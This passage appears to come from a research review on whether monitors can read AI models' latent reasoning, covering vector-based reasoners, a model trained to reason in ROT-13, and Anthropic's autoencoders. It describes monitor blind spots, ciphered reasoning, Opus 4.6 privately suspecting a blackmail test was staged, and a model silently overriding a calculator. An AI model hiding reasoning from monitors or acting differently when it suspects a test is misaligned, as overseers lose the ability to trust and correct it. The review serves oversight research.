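In one problem from Dilgren and Wiegreffe's study, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The researchers listed the ten most likely tokens for each vector in a Coconut version of GPT-2. One list had "3" and "10" near the top, and the next had "30" first. A later list had "5" and "8" near the top, and the one after it had "40" first. The last list had "70" first. Another list, in between these, included "whereas" and other tokens with no clear connection to the problem.

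To check thousands of vectors this way, they wrote a program that takes a known solution and works backwards from the answer. At each step, it looks for the result in one of the lists and for the numbers that went into it in earlier lists. It ignores plus and times signs because the vectors rarely contain them. In the Coconut version of GPT-2, the program found a complete valid solution for 65% of the problems the model had answered correctly. This rose to 93% when the program could also take numbers from the question, which the model can look up directly.

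In the other three models, the program found a solution for 65% to 71% of correct answers if it could use numbers from the question, but only 8% to 17% if it couldn't. These models seem to store the results of steps but not the numbers that go into them. As a control, the researchers had the program look for the solutions to five unrelated problems. It found at least one in only 2% to 8% of cases, so the lists weren't so long that they would match any solution.

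Someone monitoring a model usually doesn't have the right solution to search for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe developed a second method. It assumes that the most likely number in each vector is the result of a step, and looks for calculations that could have produced that number. It then tests each candidate by changing the question. For example, if a vector holds 10 × 3 = 30, changing the time per crossword from 10 minutes to 12 should change the vector's top number to 36. The method tries three such changes for every step and combines the confirmed steps.

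The test used 460 problems with suitable numbers. For the Coconut version of GPT-2, the method recovered a full chain of steps for 93% of correct answers when one of the three changes had to work as expected, and for 67% when all three did. The recovery rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers. It was also up to 49 points lower for the larger Coconut model, but CODI showed no such difference between sizes.

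The low success rate on wrong answers is useful in practice, because a chain that can't be decoded is a sign that the answer may be wrong. But it makes the method less useful for oversight, where understanding a model matters most when it does something unexpected, and those are the cases where the method recovered the least.

The other group's work on CODI gives better evidence that the model uses the numbers in its vectors. The researchers wrote 20 templates for three-step problems. In one, a team of 3 recruits 5 members, and then everyone recruits 2 more people, so the results are 8 members, 16 new recruits and 24 people in total. The logit lens showed 8 in the third vector and 16 in the fifth. Accuracy stayed the same when the researchers replaced these vectors with averages from other problems that had the same intermediate results, but it fell when the averages came from problems with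 different results. Replacing the fifth vector with one of these different averages sometimes changed the final answer to the one the new value implied, and did so much more often than replacing it with a random vector.

They also blurred the numbers in the question by averaging its hidden states over 50 versions of the same problem, after which the model almost never answered correctly. Restoring the continuous thoughts raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% for an intact question. Continuous thoughts from different problems with the same intermediate results worked just as well, so the model was getting little useful information from them beyond the intermediate numbers.

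### Steering larger models

Most of this work used models with about a billion parameters or fewer. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained Coconut and CODI versions of models with up to 8 billion. A linear formula could convert these models' continuous thoughts into something close to the hidden states a model has when it writes out the same steps. When the researchers read the vectors as words, the most likely token was correct 38% of the time.

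Chang and colleagues conclude that the vectors are faithful, compressed records of reasoning and that the early ones are critical, but their own causal tests give weaker support. Removing all the continuous thoughts changed only 10.7% of answers. Transplanting whole sequences of continuous thoughts from one problem to another changed 2.5% of answers, compared with 95% when they transplanted a written chain of thought.

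They stress that latent transplants moved the model towards the other problem's answer more often than written ones, in 48.3% of cases against 30.0%. But if any small shift in the probabilities counts as movement, 48.3% is about what chance would give.

Small, deliberate changes to an early vector had more effect. Moving it in the direction that most increased the probability of the correct answer changed 24.1% of answers. This shows that the vector can influence the result, but not that it normally contains a readable step. The researchers then used their findings to adjust the vectors as the model ran, which improved accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points across mathematics and common-sense benchmarks. The gains were consistent but small, as one would expect if the researchers understood the vectors only partly.

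Chang and colleagues also found that latent reasoning worked much better in models that use the same table of vectors to read and predict tokens. This supports the earlier point that hidden states make poorer inputs in large models, which usually have separate tables.

### Reading Huginn between loops

Huginn was not trained to compress written solutions, so there is less reason to expect its hidden states to resemble steps in a worked solution. BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, the result of a 30-hour research sprint, found that the ordinary logit lens, which skips Huginn's closing layers, produced unreadable output. Including those layers made the later states readable.

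The correct answer to 732 + 359 is 1091. At the third digit, the most likely token was "0" through the 22nd loop and "9" from the 23rd, so the model would have given the wrong answer with only 16 loops. On a bakery problem, the lens also showed the word "adding".

This shows when the model reaches its answer, but not how it gets there. The sprint covered few examples and had no tests that changed the hidden states. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe's summary, a more extensive 2025 study by Lu and colleagues found evidence against both gradual refinement and step-by-step reasoning in Huginn, and reading the states as words became less meaningful as depth increased. But the answer did improve from loop to loop in some of the sprint's examples, so the disagreement may come from the choice of problems. Researchers can't be sure what kind of computation Huginn performs until someone patches hidden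 states between its loops on a wide range of tasks.

### A model that reasons in cipher

Reasoning written as text can also become unreadable, and hidden states might then help translate it. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, tested this on a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They trained it to reason in ROT-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and to answer in normal English. The training data was about 85,500 of the original model's responses, with the reasoning converted to the cipher.

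The test had 50 questions about the capital of the state in which a famous person was born or died. One described the first American woman in space without naming her, so the model had to identify Sally Ride and then California. In cipher, the model named the correct person 73.5% of the time and the correct state 83.7% of the time.

The logit lens often showed the English word in the middle and later layers while the model was still spelling out the encoded one, and it worked best at around layer 58. Fang and Marks then built a decoder that needs no knowledge of the cipher. It takes the most likely token at each position in layer 58, drops repetitions, and has a small language model turn the result into readable English. A larger model compared these translations with the real reasoning and rated them well above the controls. Keeping only the lens's high-confidence tokens improved the translations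 considerably.

This is encouraging, because the decoder recovered whole passages from a fairly large model. But ROT-13 replaces each English word with one encoded word, and the model had learned to reason in English long before light retraining added the cipher. The model probably kept working in English and encoded its words at the end. Fang and Marks warn that a code that develops during reinforcement learning could be more complex and might not correspond neatly to English, and that the hidden states might also move away from English.

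### DiffusionGemma's drafts

DiffusionGemma is a much more capable model than the small Coconut and CODI models, and it passes vectors between its steps by design. Google DeepMind adapted it from Gemma 4 26B A4B, an ordinary language model. The company's researchers then examined how much of its reasoning people can follow, in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*

A text diffusion model writes a whole block of text at once and improves it over several rounds. DiffusionGemma starts with a canvas of 256 random tokens. In each round, it processes the entire canvas, including later words, and computes probabilities for the token at every position. It keeps the tokens predicted with high confidence and replaces the others with new random ones. When the block is finished, the software adds it to the prompt and the model starts the next block.

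The canvas of tokens is readable, but the model also passes a vector for each position to the next round. That vector is a mixture of possible tokens, much like the vectors in Soft Thinking. If "cat" and "dog" are about equally likely at a position, the canvas may show only one of them, or a random token, while the vector contains both.

The model's opaque serial depth depends heavily on whether these vectors count as readable. If they don't, hidden computation can continue through all the rounds, up to 48. The researchers' program then gives DiffusionGemma a depth of 608,016, which is 28.6 times the ordinary Gemma 4 model's 21,235. In practice, DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, so its typical depth is about a third of that maximum. If the vectors count as readable, the longest hidden path is a single round, and the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of Gemma 4.

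The researchers tested whether the vectors carry anything important beyond a few likely words. Before each round, they kept the exact probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position and set the rest to a single constant. When they kept only the eight most likely tokens, or only those with a probability above 3%, the model scored as well as before on programming, mathematics and science benchmarks, so it did not need most of what its vectors contained.

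The researchers also checked what the remaining tokens were, using 800 prompts from real chatbot conversations. With the 3% threshold, over 85% of the tokens were guesses at the final text, even in the earliest rounds. They matched or resembled a word in the final text no more than ten places away. The eight-token version left many unrelated tokens, which were probably noise, but the researchers couldn't rule out that these carried hidden reasoning.

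This is good evidence for the lower figure, but not proof. The remaining tokens kept their exact probabilities, which could in principle carry information that a list of words leaves out. Benchmark averages could also hide a few problems on which the model needs more of the vector. Redwood Research's rule doesn't depend on such tests, so the depth it assigns to DiffusionGemma remains high.

For a more practical test, the researchers used Guan and colleagues' monitorability evaluations, in which a monitor tries to work out facts about a model's behaviour from its text. DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4, despite writing shorter chains of thought. However, its responses covered many canvases, which it writes in order, like an ordinary model, so the evaluations don't show how well a monitor would do if all the reasoning took place on one canvas.

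Following how the model arrives at its text proved harder than reading its drafts. The model often works out of order. On a question about photosynthesis, it predicted the length of its answer almost exactly after a single round, before settling most of the words. In programs, it tends to write the central logic first and then fill in the variables that appear above it.

The researchers also asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told the model to give its answer before its reasoning. An early draft mixed two versions of the text, one with a two-digit answer (most likely 12) and one with a single digit. By the fourth round, the model had chosen 9. It then worked out the reasoning further down the canvas and went back to change the answer to 8, which is correct. The final text therefore gives the answer before the reasoning that produced it. The model committed to some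 other answers too early and failed to correct them.

In another test, the model had to continue a series in which each number depends on earlier ones, but write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. Sometimes it first wrote the 3, used it to work out the next numbers, and only then replaced it with "Gold". The 3 was a necessary step, but it doesn't appear in the final text. A monitor would have to read all the intermediate drafts to see it, which would make monitoring slower and more expensive.

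The researchers found no convincing case of the model representing two texts with very different meanings at the same time, but they suspect it could. They also struggled to get the logit lens to work on the layers within a round. Their results cover what the model passes from one round to the next, and most of the computation inside each round remains unexplained.

The researchers warn against assuming that the next model of this kind will be as easy to read. DiffusionGemma builds its vectors from the vectors for words, so they start out close to language. A different design, or a large amount of reinforcement learning on final results, could make them much harder to read. Larger canvases would also leave room for more reasoning between readable blocks. The researchers want developers to repeat the audit for every new latent reasoning model.

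### Describing hidden states in sentences

When lists of likely words stop making sense, researchers will need a more expressive tool. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained such tools at Anthropic for three Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.6 (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a hidden state h and writes a description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to produce the original numbers. Training minimises the average squared distance between h and the reconstruction ĥ:

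error = average of |h − ĥ|²

The researchers compare this error with that of a crude guess, the average hidden state h̄:

share explained = 1 − error / (average of |h − h̄|²)

A score of 0 means reconstructing from the descriptions is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that allow a closer reconstruction.

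Without preparation, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never received a hidden state as an input. The researchers first trained both parts on another Claude model's summaries of the text leading up to each hidden state. This gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, which the main training raised to 0.6 to 0.8. The descriptions also became more informative on five tests with known answers, though some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% for Opus 4.6 on a classification test.

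The tool has already helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions suggested that, well before it wrote any Russian, the model persistently represented the user as a Russian speaker despite the English prompts. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

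In another case, the researchers gave the model a calculator that wrongly returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had already worked out 491 and relied on that instead of the calculator's result. A separate method for tracing the computation supported this account.

Because the reconstructor turns text into hidden states, the researchers could also edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changed to match. When Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyming couplet with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both versions into hidden states and added the difference to the model's own hidden states. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time, though some of the lines were strange. In another test, changing "reward" to "penalty" in a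 description made the model choose odd numbers, as the user had asked, more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so the description had probably captured something that influenced the choice.

The descriptions can also reveal thoughts the model doesn't write down. Opus 4.6 was given an opportunity to blackmail an engineer in one test. It declined and never mentioned in its reasoning that this might be a test, but one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Across many conversations, signs of such suspicion were common in safety tests and rare in ordinary use, and became less common when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

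### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

The training objective does not reward a description for being true. The two models could, for example, develop a private code in which the choice of words carries the information, regardless of their meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The reconstruction became only slightly worse, so there is little sign of a code so far.

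False details are a more immediate problem. One description, for a text about Korean historical records, named a source that the text didn't mention. This kind of mistake can still help the reconstructor, because the name points towards the right country, period and subject. The researchers found that removing true claims from descriptions hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, but that false claims on the right subject helped more than unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy to show which individual claims were true. False claims were about as common at the end of training as at the start, even though reconstruction had improved greatly.

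A description can also leave out important information. A score of 0.8 means a fifth of the variation in the hidden states remains unexplained. If a model's plan to deceive its overseers accounted for 1% of the variation, a description could omit the plan and still score as high as 0.99.

The researchers can check the tool's claims about the text by reading the text, but they can't check its claims about what the model was thinking this way. So they trust broad themes more than details, give more weight to claims that recur at several positions, and use other methods to confirm anything important. With these precautions, the tool is a good source of hypotheses. In a test with a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with the tool were better at finding the cause of the misalignment than agents without it.

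Anthropic has since made this kind of work a priority. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the company's interpretability team has moved from trying to account for everything in a neural network to research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models now do more of their thinking without words. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Some of Anthropic's monitors are already based on tools that turn hidden states into text, but the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

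### What a fair test would need

In the most successful of these experiments, the models' training or design had kept their hidden states close to words. Coconut and CODI learned from written solutions, DiffusionGemma builds its vectors from token vectors, and the cipher model had already learned to reason in English. Huginn's hidden states were less constrained in this way, and the evidence on Huginn is the least clear. Claude is far more capable than the other models, but it still does its long reasoning in text, and the autoencoder describes only one hidden state at a time.

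The reasoning in these tasks was also easy to decode because researchers knew which intermediate numbers or names to expect, and most of these fit in a single token. A plan to win someone's trust or hide a mistake has no such obvious parts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suspect that their results may depend on the written solutions used in training, and that the same methods could fail on a model that learned latent reasoning during pretraining.

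A strong latent reasoner could still be readable. It would have to store intermediate results somewhere, and patching can locate them even if they don't look like words. But a convincing test would need a different kind of model, one that is capable, does its long reasoning in vectors and fails on hard tasks when testers remove those vectors. Ideally, it would also have had a great deal of reinforcement learning on final results and no written solutions to imitate, since that combination seems most likely to produce vectors with unfamiliar meanings.

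The testers would need to know something about the model that the people decoding it don't. They could train some copies to pursue a hidden goal and leave others unchanged, then ask the decoders which copies have the goal and what it is. The DiffusionGemma researchers similarly suggest training that model to plan during its drafts and keep the plan out of the final text. Either test would need to include normal copies, because a tool that finds a hidden plan in every model is useless as a monitor.

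A plausible translation proves very little, because a good language model can invent a sensible account of the reasoning from the question and answer alone. The decoded reasoning should predict things that such a guess can't, like the specific mistake a model is about to make, or how its answer will change when testers edit one of its vectors. Testers should report results for wrong answers and unusual behaviour separately, because a high average could come entirely from cases where the model behaved as expected.

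## Whether a new medium brings new concepts

The decoders that worked best on latent reasoning mostly recovered numbers and names. A stronger latent reasoner might use concepts that nobody has a word for, but people often conflate this with the claim that it reasons in vectors, which doesn't imply it.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will get worse overnight. In one version, the model feeds a vector back to itself, and a decoder translates it as "the kidneys are failing", which is a concept every doctor knows even though the medium is new. In another version, the model writes in plain English: "Group 7 patient, check again in two hours." Group 7 is a pattern across forty measurements that the model learned in training, and it matches no known diagnosis, so a doctor can read the sentence without knowing what "Group 7" means.

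The doctor could still learn a good deal about group 7, for example by recording what happens to its members and testing which measurements put a patient in it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) calls this experimental identification and distinguishes it from semantic interpretation, which would mean explaining in human concepts what the patients have in common. "Xeno-representation" is the paper's term for any distinction that a model reliably uses and for which people have no adequate concept.

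This is a stronger claim than most talk of "alien" AI. It excludes greater ability, strange goals that people can still describe, and ideas that people probably wouldn't have thought of but can understand once they see them. The chess ideas that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero would not count. The distinction is less important for oversight than the definition suggests, because someone who has to monitor a model today can't use a concept that takes an expert a year to learn.

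### Vectors without a pull towards words

The main argument for expecting new concepts is that nothing in training rewards a continuous thought for staying near the meaning of a word, whereas a written step has to be a token that people already use.

*Reflections on Neuralese*, an essay on an online forum, adds a geometric version of the argument. Feeding a vector back helps only if it carries information that choosing a token would have discarded, so translating the vector into its nearest token loses that information. Token vectors are also very sparse in the space of possible vectors, so a concept useful to the model may lie far from all of them and have no short translation.

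A hidden state's distance from the nearest token is a poor measure of whether people can understand it, because people express most ideas in phrases and sentences. At 16 bits per number, a hidden state in Gemma 3 1B takes up 18,432 bits, the capacity of 1,024 tokens from the model's vocabulary. A page or two of text could therefore hold everything in the vector, but text that merely encoded the numbers would explain nothing. Whether people can understand the vector depends on whether its contents have a reasonably short description in terms they already understand.

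The essay also explains why translation is hard without a dictionary. In earlier work, two AI agents looked at the same pair of bird pictures, and one told the other in vectors which bird had a star. Researchers then trained a classifier to identify the starred picture from the message. This translates a message into the situation that produced it, which works when the agents are cooperating. But a model asked for secure code could think either "I'm going to write this faithfully" or "I'm going to deceive the user", and this kind of translator would give both thoughts the same meaning because they arise from the same request.

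Pierucci and colleagues argue mathematically that possible distinctions far outnumber descriptions. They count every possible set of a network's internal states as a property, so a network with N possible states has 2^N properties. Even ten neurons that are either on or off have 1,024 states and 2^1024 properties, a number with 309 digits. If the network has infinitely many states, its properties outnumber all possible finite descriptions.

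The proof is correct, but it would also apply to an idealised thermostat. Nearly all of these properties are arbitrary groupings that no computation uses. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and treat the existence of xeno-representations in trained models as an open empirical question.

Their examples from the senses are more persuasive. One neural network learned a map of smells from the structure of molecules. The map places smells that people find similar close together, and predicts how distantly related animals respond to smells. Many languages have few words for smells, so the map contains a lot of useful structure that people can't easily describe. Artificial noses and touch sensors divide up the physical world differently from human senses, so they could produce distinctions further from anything people perceive.

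People can have a concept without having a separate word for it. Russian speakers have to choose between separate words for lighter and darker blue. English speakers can just say "blue", but they can still see the difference and learn the Russian words. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that concepts vary between cultures, so there is no single set of human concepts to compare a model with. It warns that training on human text doesn't guarantee that a model's representations will match familiar concepts or break down neatly into them.

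### New ideas in plain text

A model could also move beyond human concepts without using vectors. One commenter on *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* suggested that an AI able to keep learning while it works could invent a concept, learn to use it fluently, and then build the next one on top of it. Many fast rounds of this could produce a large body of technical and cultural knowledge, including new languages. The commenter argued that a chain of thought in standard tokens would then no longer help with translation, and the model's hidden states would stop making sense to people too.

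Human mathematics shows that the first part is plausible. A research paper may use only English words and defined terms, but someone without the right training can't follow it. People can catch up because textbooks explain each term through earlier ones. An AI's concepts might be just as learnable if it left good definitions, but people would learn them at human speed while the AI kept adding more. A monitor that has to decide within seconds whether to stop an action wouldn't have time to learn them.

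Another commenter questioned both parts of the argument, noting that reasoning models already write illegible passages without continual learning, and that Fang and Marks decoded the reasoning of a model that used a cipher. The commenter added that nobody seemed to have tried this on reasoning that reinforcement learning had made illegible. The cipher result is also a weak reply because the concepts in the encoded reasoning were familiar.

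One possible remedy is to name new concepts. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) studies new words as a way to control models and get them to describe concepts. It cites evidence that text that seems meaningless to people can carry concepts between models of the same family, and suggests turning those concepts into new words that researchers could study. A new word helps only if someone can also explain it, as with "group 7".

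### Familiar concepts in ordinary hidden states

The argument from training has a serious weakness, because every language model already contains vectors of this kind. Nobody trains the middle layers of an ordinary transformer to match English words. Training adjusts them in whatever way improves the final prediction, and this same process is supposed to fill continuous thoughts with unfamiliar contents.

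Yet the studies that Pierucci and colleagues review found many recognisable concepts in those layers, including sentiment, places, dates and truth. In one study, removing a single direction from a model's hidden states made it refuse far fewer requests, so the model was using that direction. Vectors can evidently represent human concepts, even when nothing forces them to resemble words.

This is probably because those vectors help to predict human writing, and human concepts are useful for that. If so, changing the training objective could matter more than changing the medium. Coconut, CODI and similar latent reasoners started from models trained on human text, so they inherited human concepts. A long period of reinforcement learning on final answers might gradually replace those concepts, whether the model reasons in words or in vectors.

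Pierucci and colleagues object that researchers find familiar concepts because those are what they look for. This bias affects even methods that, unlike probes, don't need labels, because researchers usually judge the patterns they discover by whether people can name them. Such searches can show that a model has familiar concepts, but not what proportion of its concepts are familiar.

Pierucci and colleagues propose three criteria for identifying concepts that people don't recognise. Researchers should be able to find the same structure repeatedly, changing it should have a predictable effect on the model's computation or behaviour, and attempts to describe it in words should remain weak or inconsistent. They accept that interpretability research has so far found almost only distinctions that people recognise. Their objection therefore weakens the case that models keep using human concepts,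 but it isn't evidence that they use new ones. A structure could also be hard to describe for other reasons, for example because the method has mixed two ordinary concepts together.

### Whether different models converge

Another reason to expect familiar concepts is that the structure of the world may lead many different kinds of mind to the same useful summaries of it. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth developed this idea as the natural abstraction hypothesis. For example, a few quantities such as temperature and volume are enough to predict how hard a gas will push on a piston, and the position of each molecule hardly matters. An AI with a very different design should still find those quantities useful.

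In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a similar idea for neural networks, the platonic representation hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it as the assumption that an ideal representation of the world's statistical structure exists, and that models approach it as they improve, regardless of their architecture, task or type of data.

Researchers can test this by giving two models matching items, such as photos for a vision model and their captions for a language model. They find the k nearest neighbours of each item in each model's vectors and count how many are the same:

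score = average over all items of (number of shared neighbours / k)

Suppose the three nearest neighbours of a beagle photo are photos of a spaniel, a terrier and a wolf, and the three nearest neighbours of its caption are the captions for the spaniel, the terrier and a kennel. Two of the three match, so the score for that item is 2/3. Huh and colleagues found that more capable models tended to agree more.

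Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that large models can get higher similarity scores by chance. Some measures compare the numerical similarities between all items at once, and their chance level rises with the length of the vectors. The neighbour score is affected much less, and its chance level is 1% with 10 neighbours among 1,001 items. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. A lucky match is more likely between deeper models because there are more pairs to compare, with 576 for two 24-layer models and 2,304 for two 48-layer models.

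To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that photos no longer went with their own captions, and repeated the whole procedure, including the choice of the best layers. This gives a threshold c that unrelated representations rarely exceed. The corrected score is

(observed score − c) / (1 − c)

or zero if the observed score is below c. An observed score of 0.5 becomes 0.44 if c is 0.1, but only 0.17 if c is 0.4. After this correction, most of the convergence in the global measures disappeared. Models still agreed significantly on which items were neighbours, though not on the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on local neighbourhoods.

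In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues replied that this comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour score covers small groups and uses only which items are related, while the global measures cover all items and use exact numbers. The team built a global measure that ignores the numbers. They found the shortest set of links connecting all the items in each model, then counted how many links the two models shared. Agreement on these links survived the correction and generally grew with the models' capability.

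Agreement weakened when they also required the distances to match. Each shared link then counted for

exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ)

where D₁ and D₂ are the two models' distances for that link, after scaling, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. At τ = 1, a 10% difference in distance costs a link about 9% of its weight. At τ = 0.01, which You and colleagues call moderate, a 1% difference costs it 63%. Two models could surely share a concept without agreeing that closely, so failing the stricter tests says little about whether their concepts differ.

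Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, trace the dispute to different standards of agreement. The original hypothesis requires agreement by a very demanding standard, but its evidence comes from shared neighbours, a much looser standard. They also found that the correction for choosing the best layers could itself have removed the global trend, so they consider global convergence an open question.

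*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) raises a problem more relevant to latent reasoning. It finds that language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters are similar mainly in how they process their inputs, and much less so in the computation that turns those inputs into decisions. The similarity was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Models with random weights were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), which suggests that much of the similarity comes from a shared architecture. These figures use a measure that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated, so the exact gap is doubtful. But if models represent a problem similarly and solve it differently, convergence offers little reassurance about the intermediate steps.

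Other researchers disagree about how much has been established. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, even between models and the human brain, but finds no consensus on what the representations are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the apparent convergence is accidental correlation, and proposes examining what representations do when a model performs a task.

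Even complete convergence between models would not guarantee that people could understand their concepts, because, as Pierucci and colleagues point out, two models could arrive at the same distinction and people might still lack it. The models in these comparisons also learned largely from things people wrote or photographed, so they may agree because they share human data. Comparisons with the brain are more relevant to whether people would understand a model's concepts, but a model and a brain could respond similarly to a sentence or picture without solving problems in a similar way.

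### Continuous thoughts as objects of study

Some people argue that latent reasoning could make models easier to understand. They expect written reasoning to become unreliable, partly because training on answers also affects it. Continuous thoughts look less like answers, so this training might change them less. Each continuous thought could also hold as much as a whole sentence. Researchers would then have a single object to find, decode and edit, rather than many tokens that influence one another, written in a private language that keeps drifting.

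The person who set out this argument was about 80% confident that its main point was false. The least certain step was the assumption that packing a thought into fewer vectors helps, because each vector would then probably mix several ideas.

One reply questioned whether continuous thoughts compress anything, since the purpose of feeding back a hidden state is to avoid compressing it into a word. Another pointed out that written tokens force a model to pass regularly through states that people can understand, and that without them the model's method could become extremely tangled. But the same reply estimated that 99% of reasoning already happens between layers. If so, researchers need to learn to read hidden states whether or not models keep writing out their reasoning.

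The experiments on Coconut support the argument on arithmetic tasks but not on logic puzzles, where the models hardly needed their continuous thoughts. A separate vector is convenient to study only if the reasoning takes place in it, which training doesn't ensure. The argument also doesn't apply to looped models or the full-bandwidth transformer, whose hidden computation isn't divided into separate thoughts.

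### Concepts before and after training

Researchers can test some of these predictions by looking for the same concepts in a model before and after reinforcement learning. In May 2026, Taylor listed this among the most valuable projects for safety researchers, along with finding out whether changes in a model's concepts make it harder to build new tools for reading its internals. The UK AI Security Institute's summary *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* includes human-interpretable internal representations among the properties that may not last as developers build new systems.

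Such tests often use a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and approximates each hidden state by combining a few of them. Many features correspond to something people can name. In *SAEPO*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a dictionary of 65,536 features for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning and checked whether the old dictionary still worked, using the same texts before and after.

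It mostly did. Between 94.3% and 97.1% of the 1,000 most active features were still in the top 1,000 after training. On mathematics, the similarity between the hidden states and their reconstructions fell from 0.957 to between 0.932 and 0.940, where 1 means they point in the same direction. This drop is small, but it looks larger in terms of what the dictionary misses. The share of a hidden state's squared length that lies outside the direction of its reconstruction rose from about 8% to as much as about 13%.

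The experiment was also a fairly weak test. The model trained on 64,000 solutions, about an eightieth as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Zhao and colleagues had used the dictionary during training to decide which tokens to credit, which may have helped to preserve its features. They didn't report the same check for ordinary reinforcement learning. Because the dictionary predates training, it has no entries for new concepts, which would show up only as a slightly worse reconstruction.

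Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (a different Shi and Han), used a method that can detect new features. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models at once and gives every feature a separate strength in each. For each feature, they calculated

strength in the trained model / (strength in the original + strength in the trained model)

A feature scores 0.5 if both models share it equally and 1 if it exists only in the trained model. The researchers trained copies of the same models on the same problems, some to imitate written solutions and others by reinforcement learning.

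Most features scored about 0.5 in both cases. Imitation added many features with scores above 0.8 and removed many old ones. Reinforcement learning did much less of either and mainly changed how strongly the model used features it already had. In the smaller model, Shi and colleagues found 50 features that were more active on questions the model had learned to answer through reinforcement learning. Switching these features off made it fail on 14% to 46% of those questions, depending on the subject. Strengthening them in the original model let it answer 21% to 38% of the questions it had previously got wrong.

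This is the best available evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning quickly gives a model many new concepts. It also raises a concern about latent reasoners, because Coconut and CODI learn from written solutions, and in this experiment that kind of training changed the features more than reinforcement learning did. However, the models had at most 8 billion parameters, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder may miss some of what matters in a network.

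Their results during training were less settled. The 50 features most specific to the reinforcement-learning model changed almost entirely between checkpoints until near the end. Some of this turnover may come from using a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint, since separately trained crosscoders can divide up the same hidden states differently. But that can't easily explain all of it, because the same procedure found stable features in the models that learned by imitation.

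Old probes can also still work after a fairly large change in a model. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to recognise harmful requests. The training set paired harmful requests with harmless ones that used the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" Tsatsos then applied the probes unchanged to later versions of the same models, some of which had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, while others were chat models.

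The direction that separated harmful from harmless requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes still ranked a harmful request above a harmless one almost as often as on the original model, and sometimes more often. A probe measures only how far a hidden state lies along one direction, so after a 30-degree turn it should still capture about 87% (the cosine of 30 degrees) of the separation between the two groups. The probes kept more of the separation than expected from the angles.

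Tsatsos had also looked at models trained only by reinforcement learning, but left them out because they had hardly changed. Their hidden states had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 to those of the base models, which means they differed in direction by at most about one degree. On a second set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that merely sounded harmful, so part of what survived was a sensitivity to alarming language.

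Other probes have failed quickly. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes that worked at one point in a model's training fell to nearly chance level within 1,500 more steps. The researchers restored them in all nine cases without new labels. They compared the model's old and new hidden states on the same inputs, then fitted a formula that stretched, rotated and shifted one set to match the other. The information was therefore still in the model but stored differently.

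*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) found that performance probes kept working for much longer. A probe trained on an early checkpoint to predict the model's success still worked moderately well on the final checkpoint, scoring about 0.75, where guessing gives 0.5. How long a probe lasts evidently depends on the model, the training and what the probe reads.

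A failed probe is weak evidence of a new concept. Developers can guard against such failures by saving old checkpoints and recalibrating their probes. If the concept itself had changed, recalibration would not restore the old reading.

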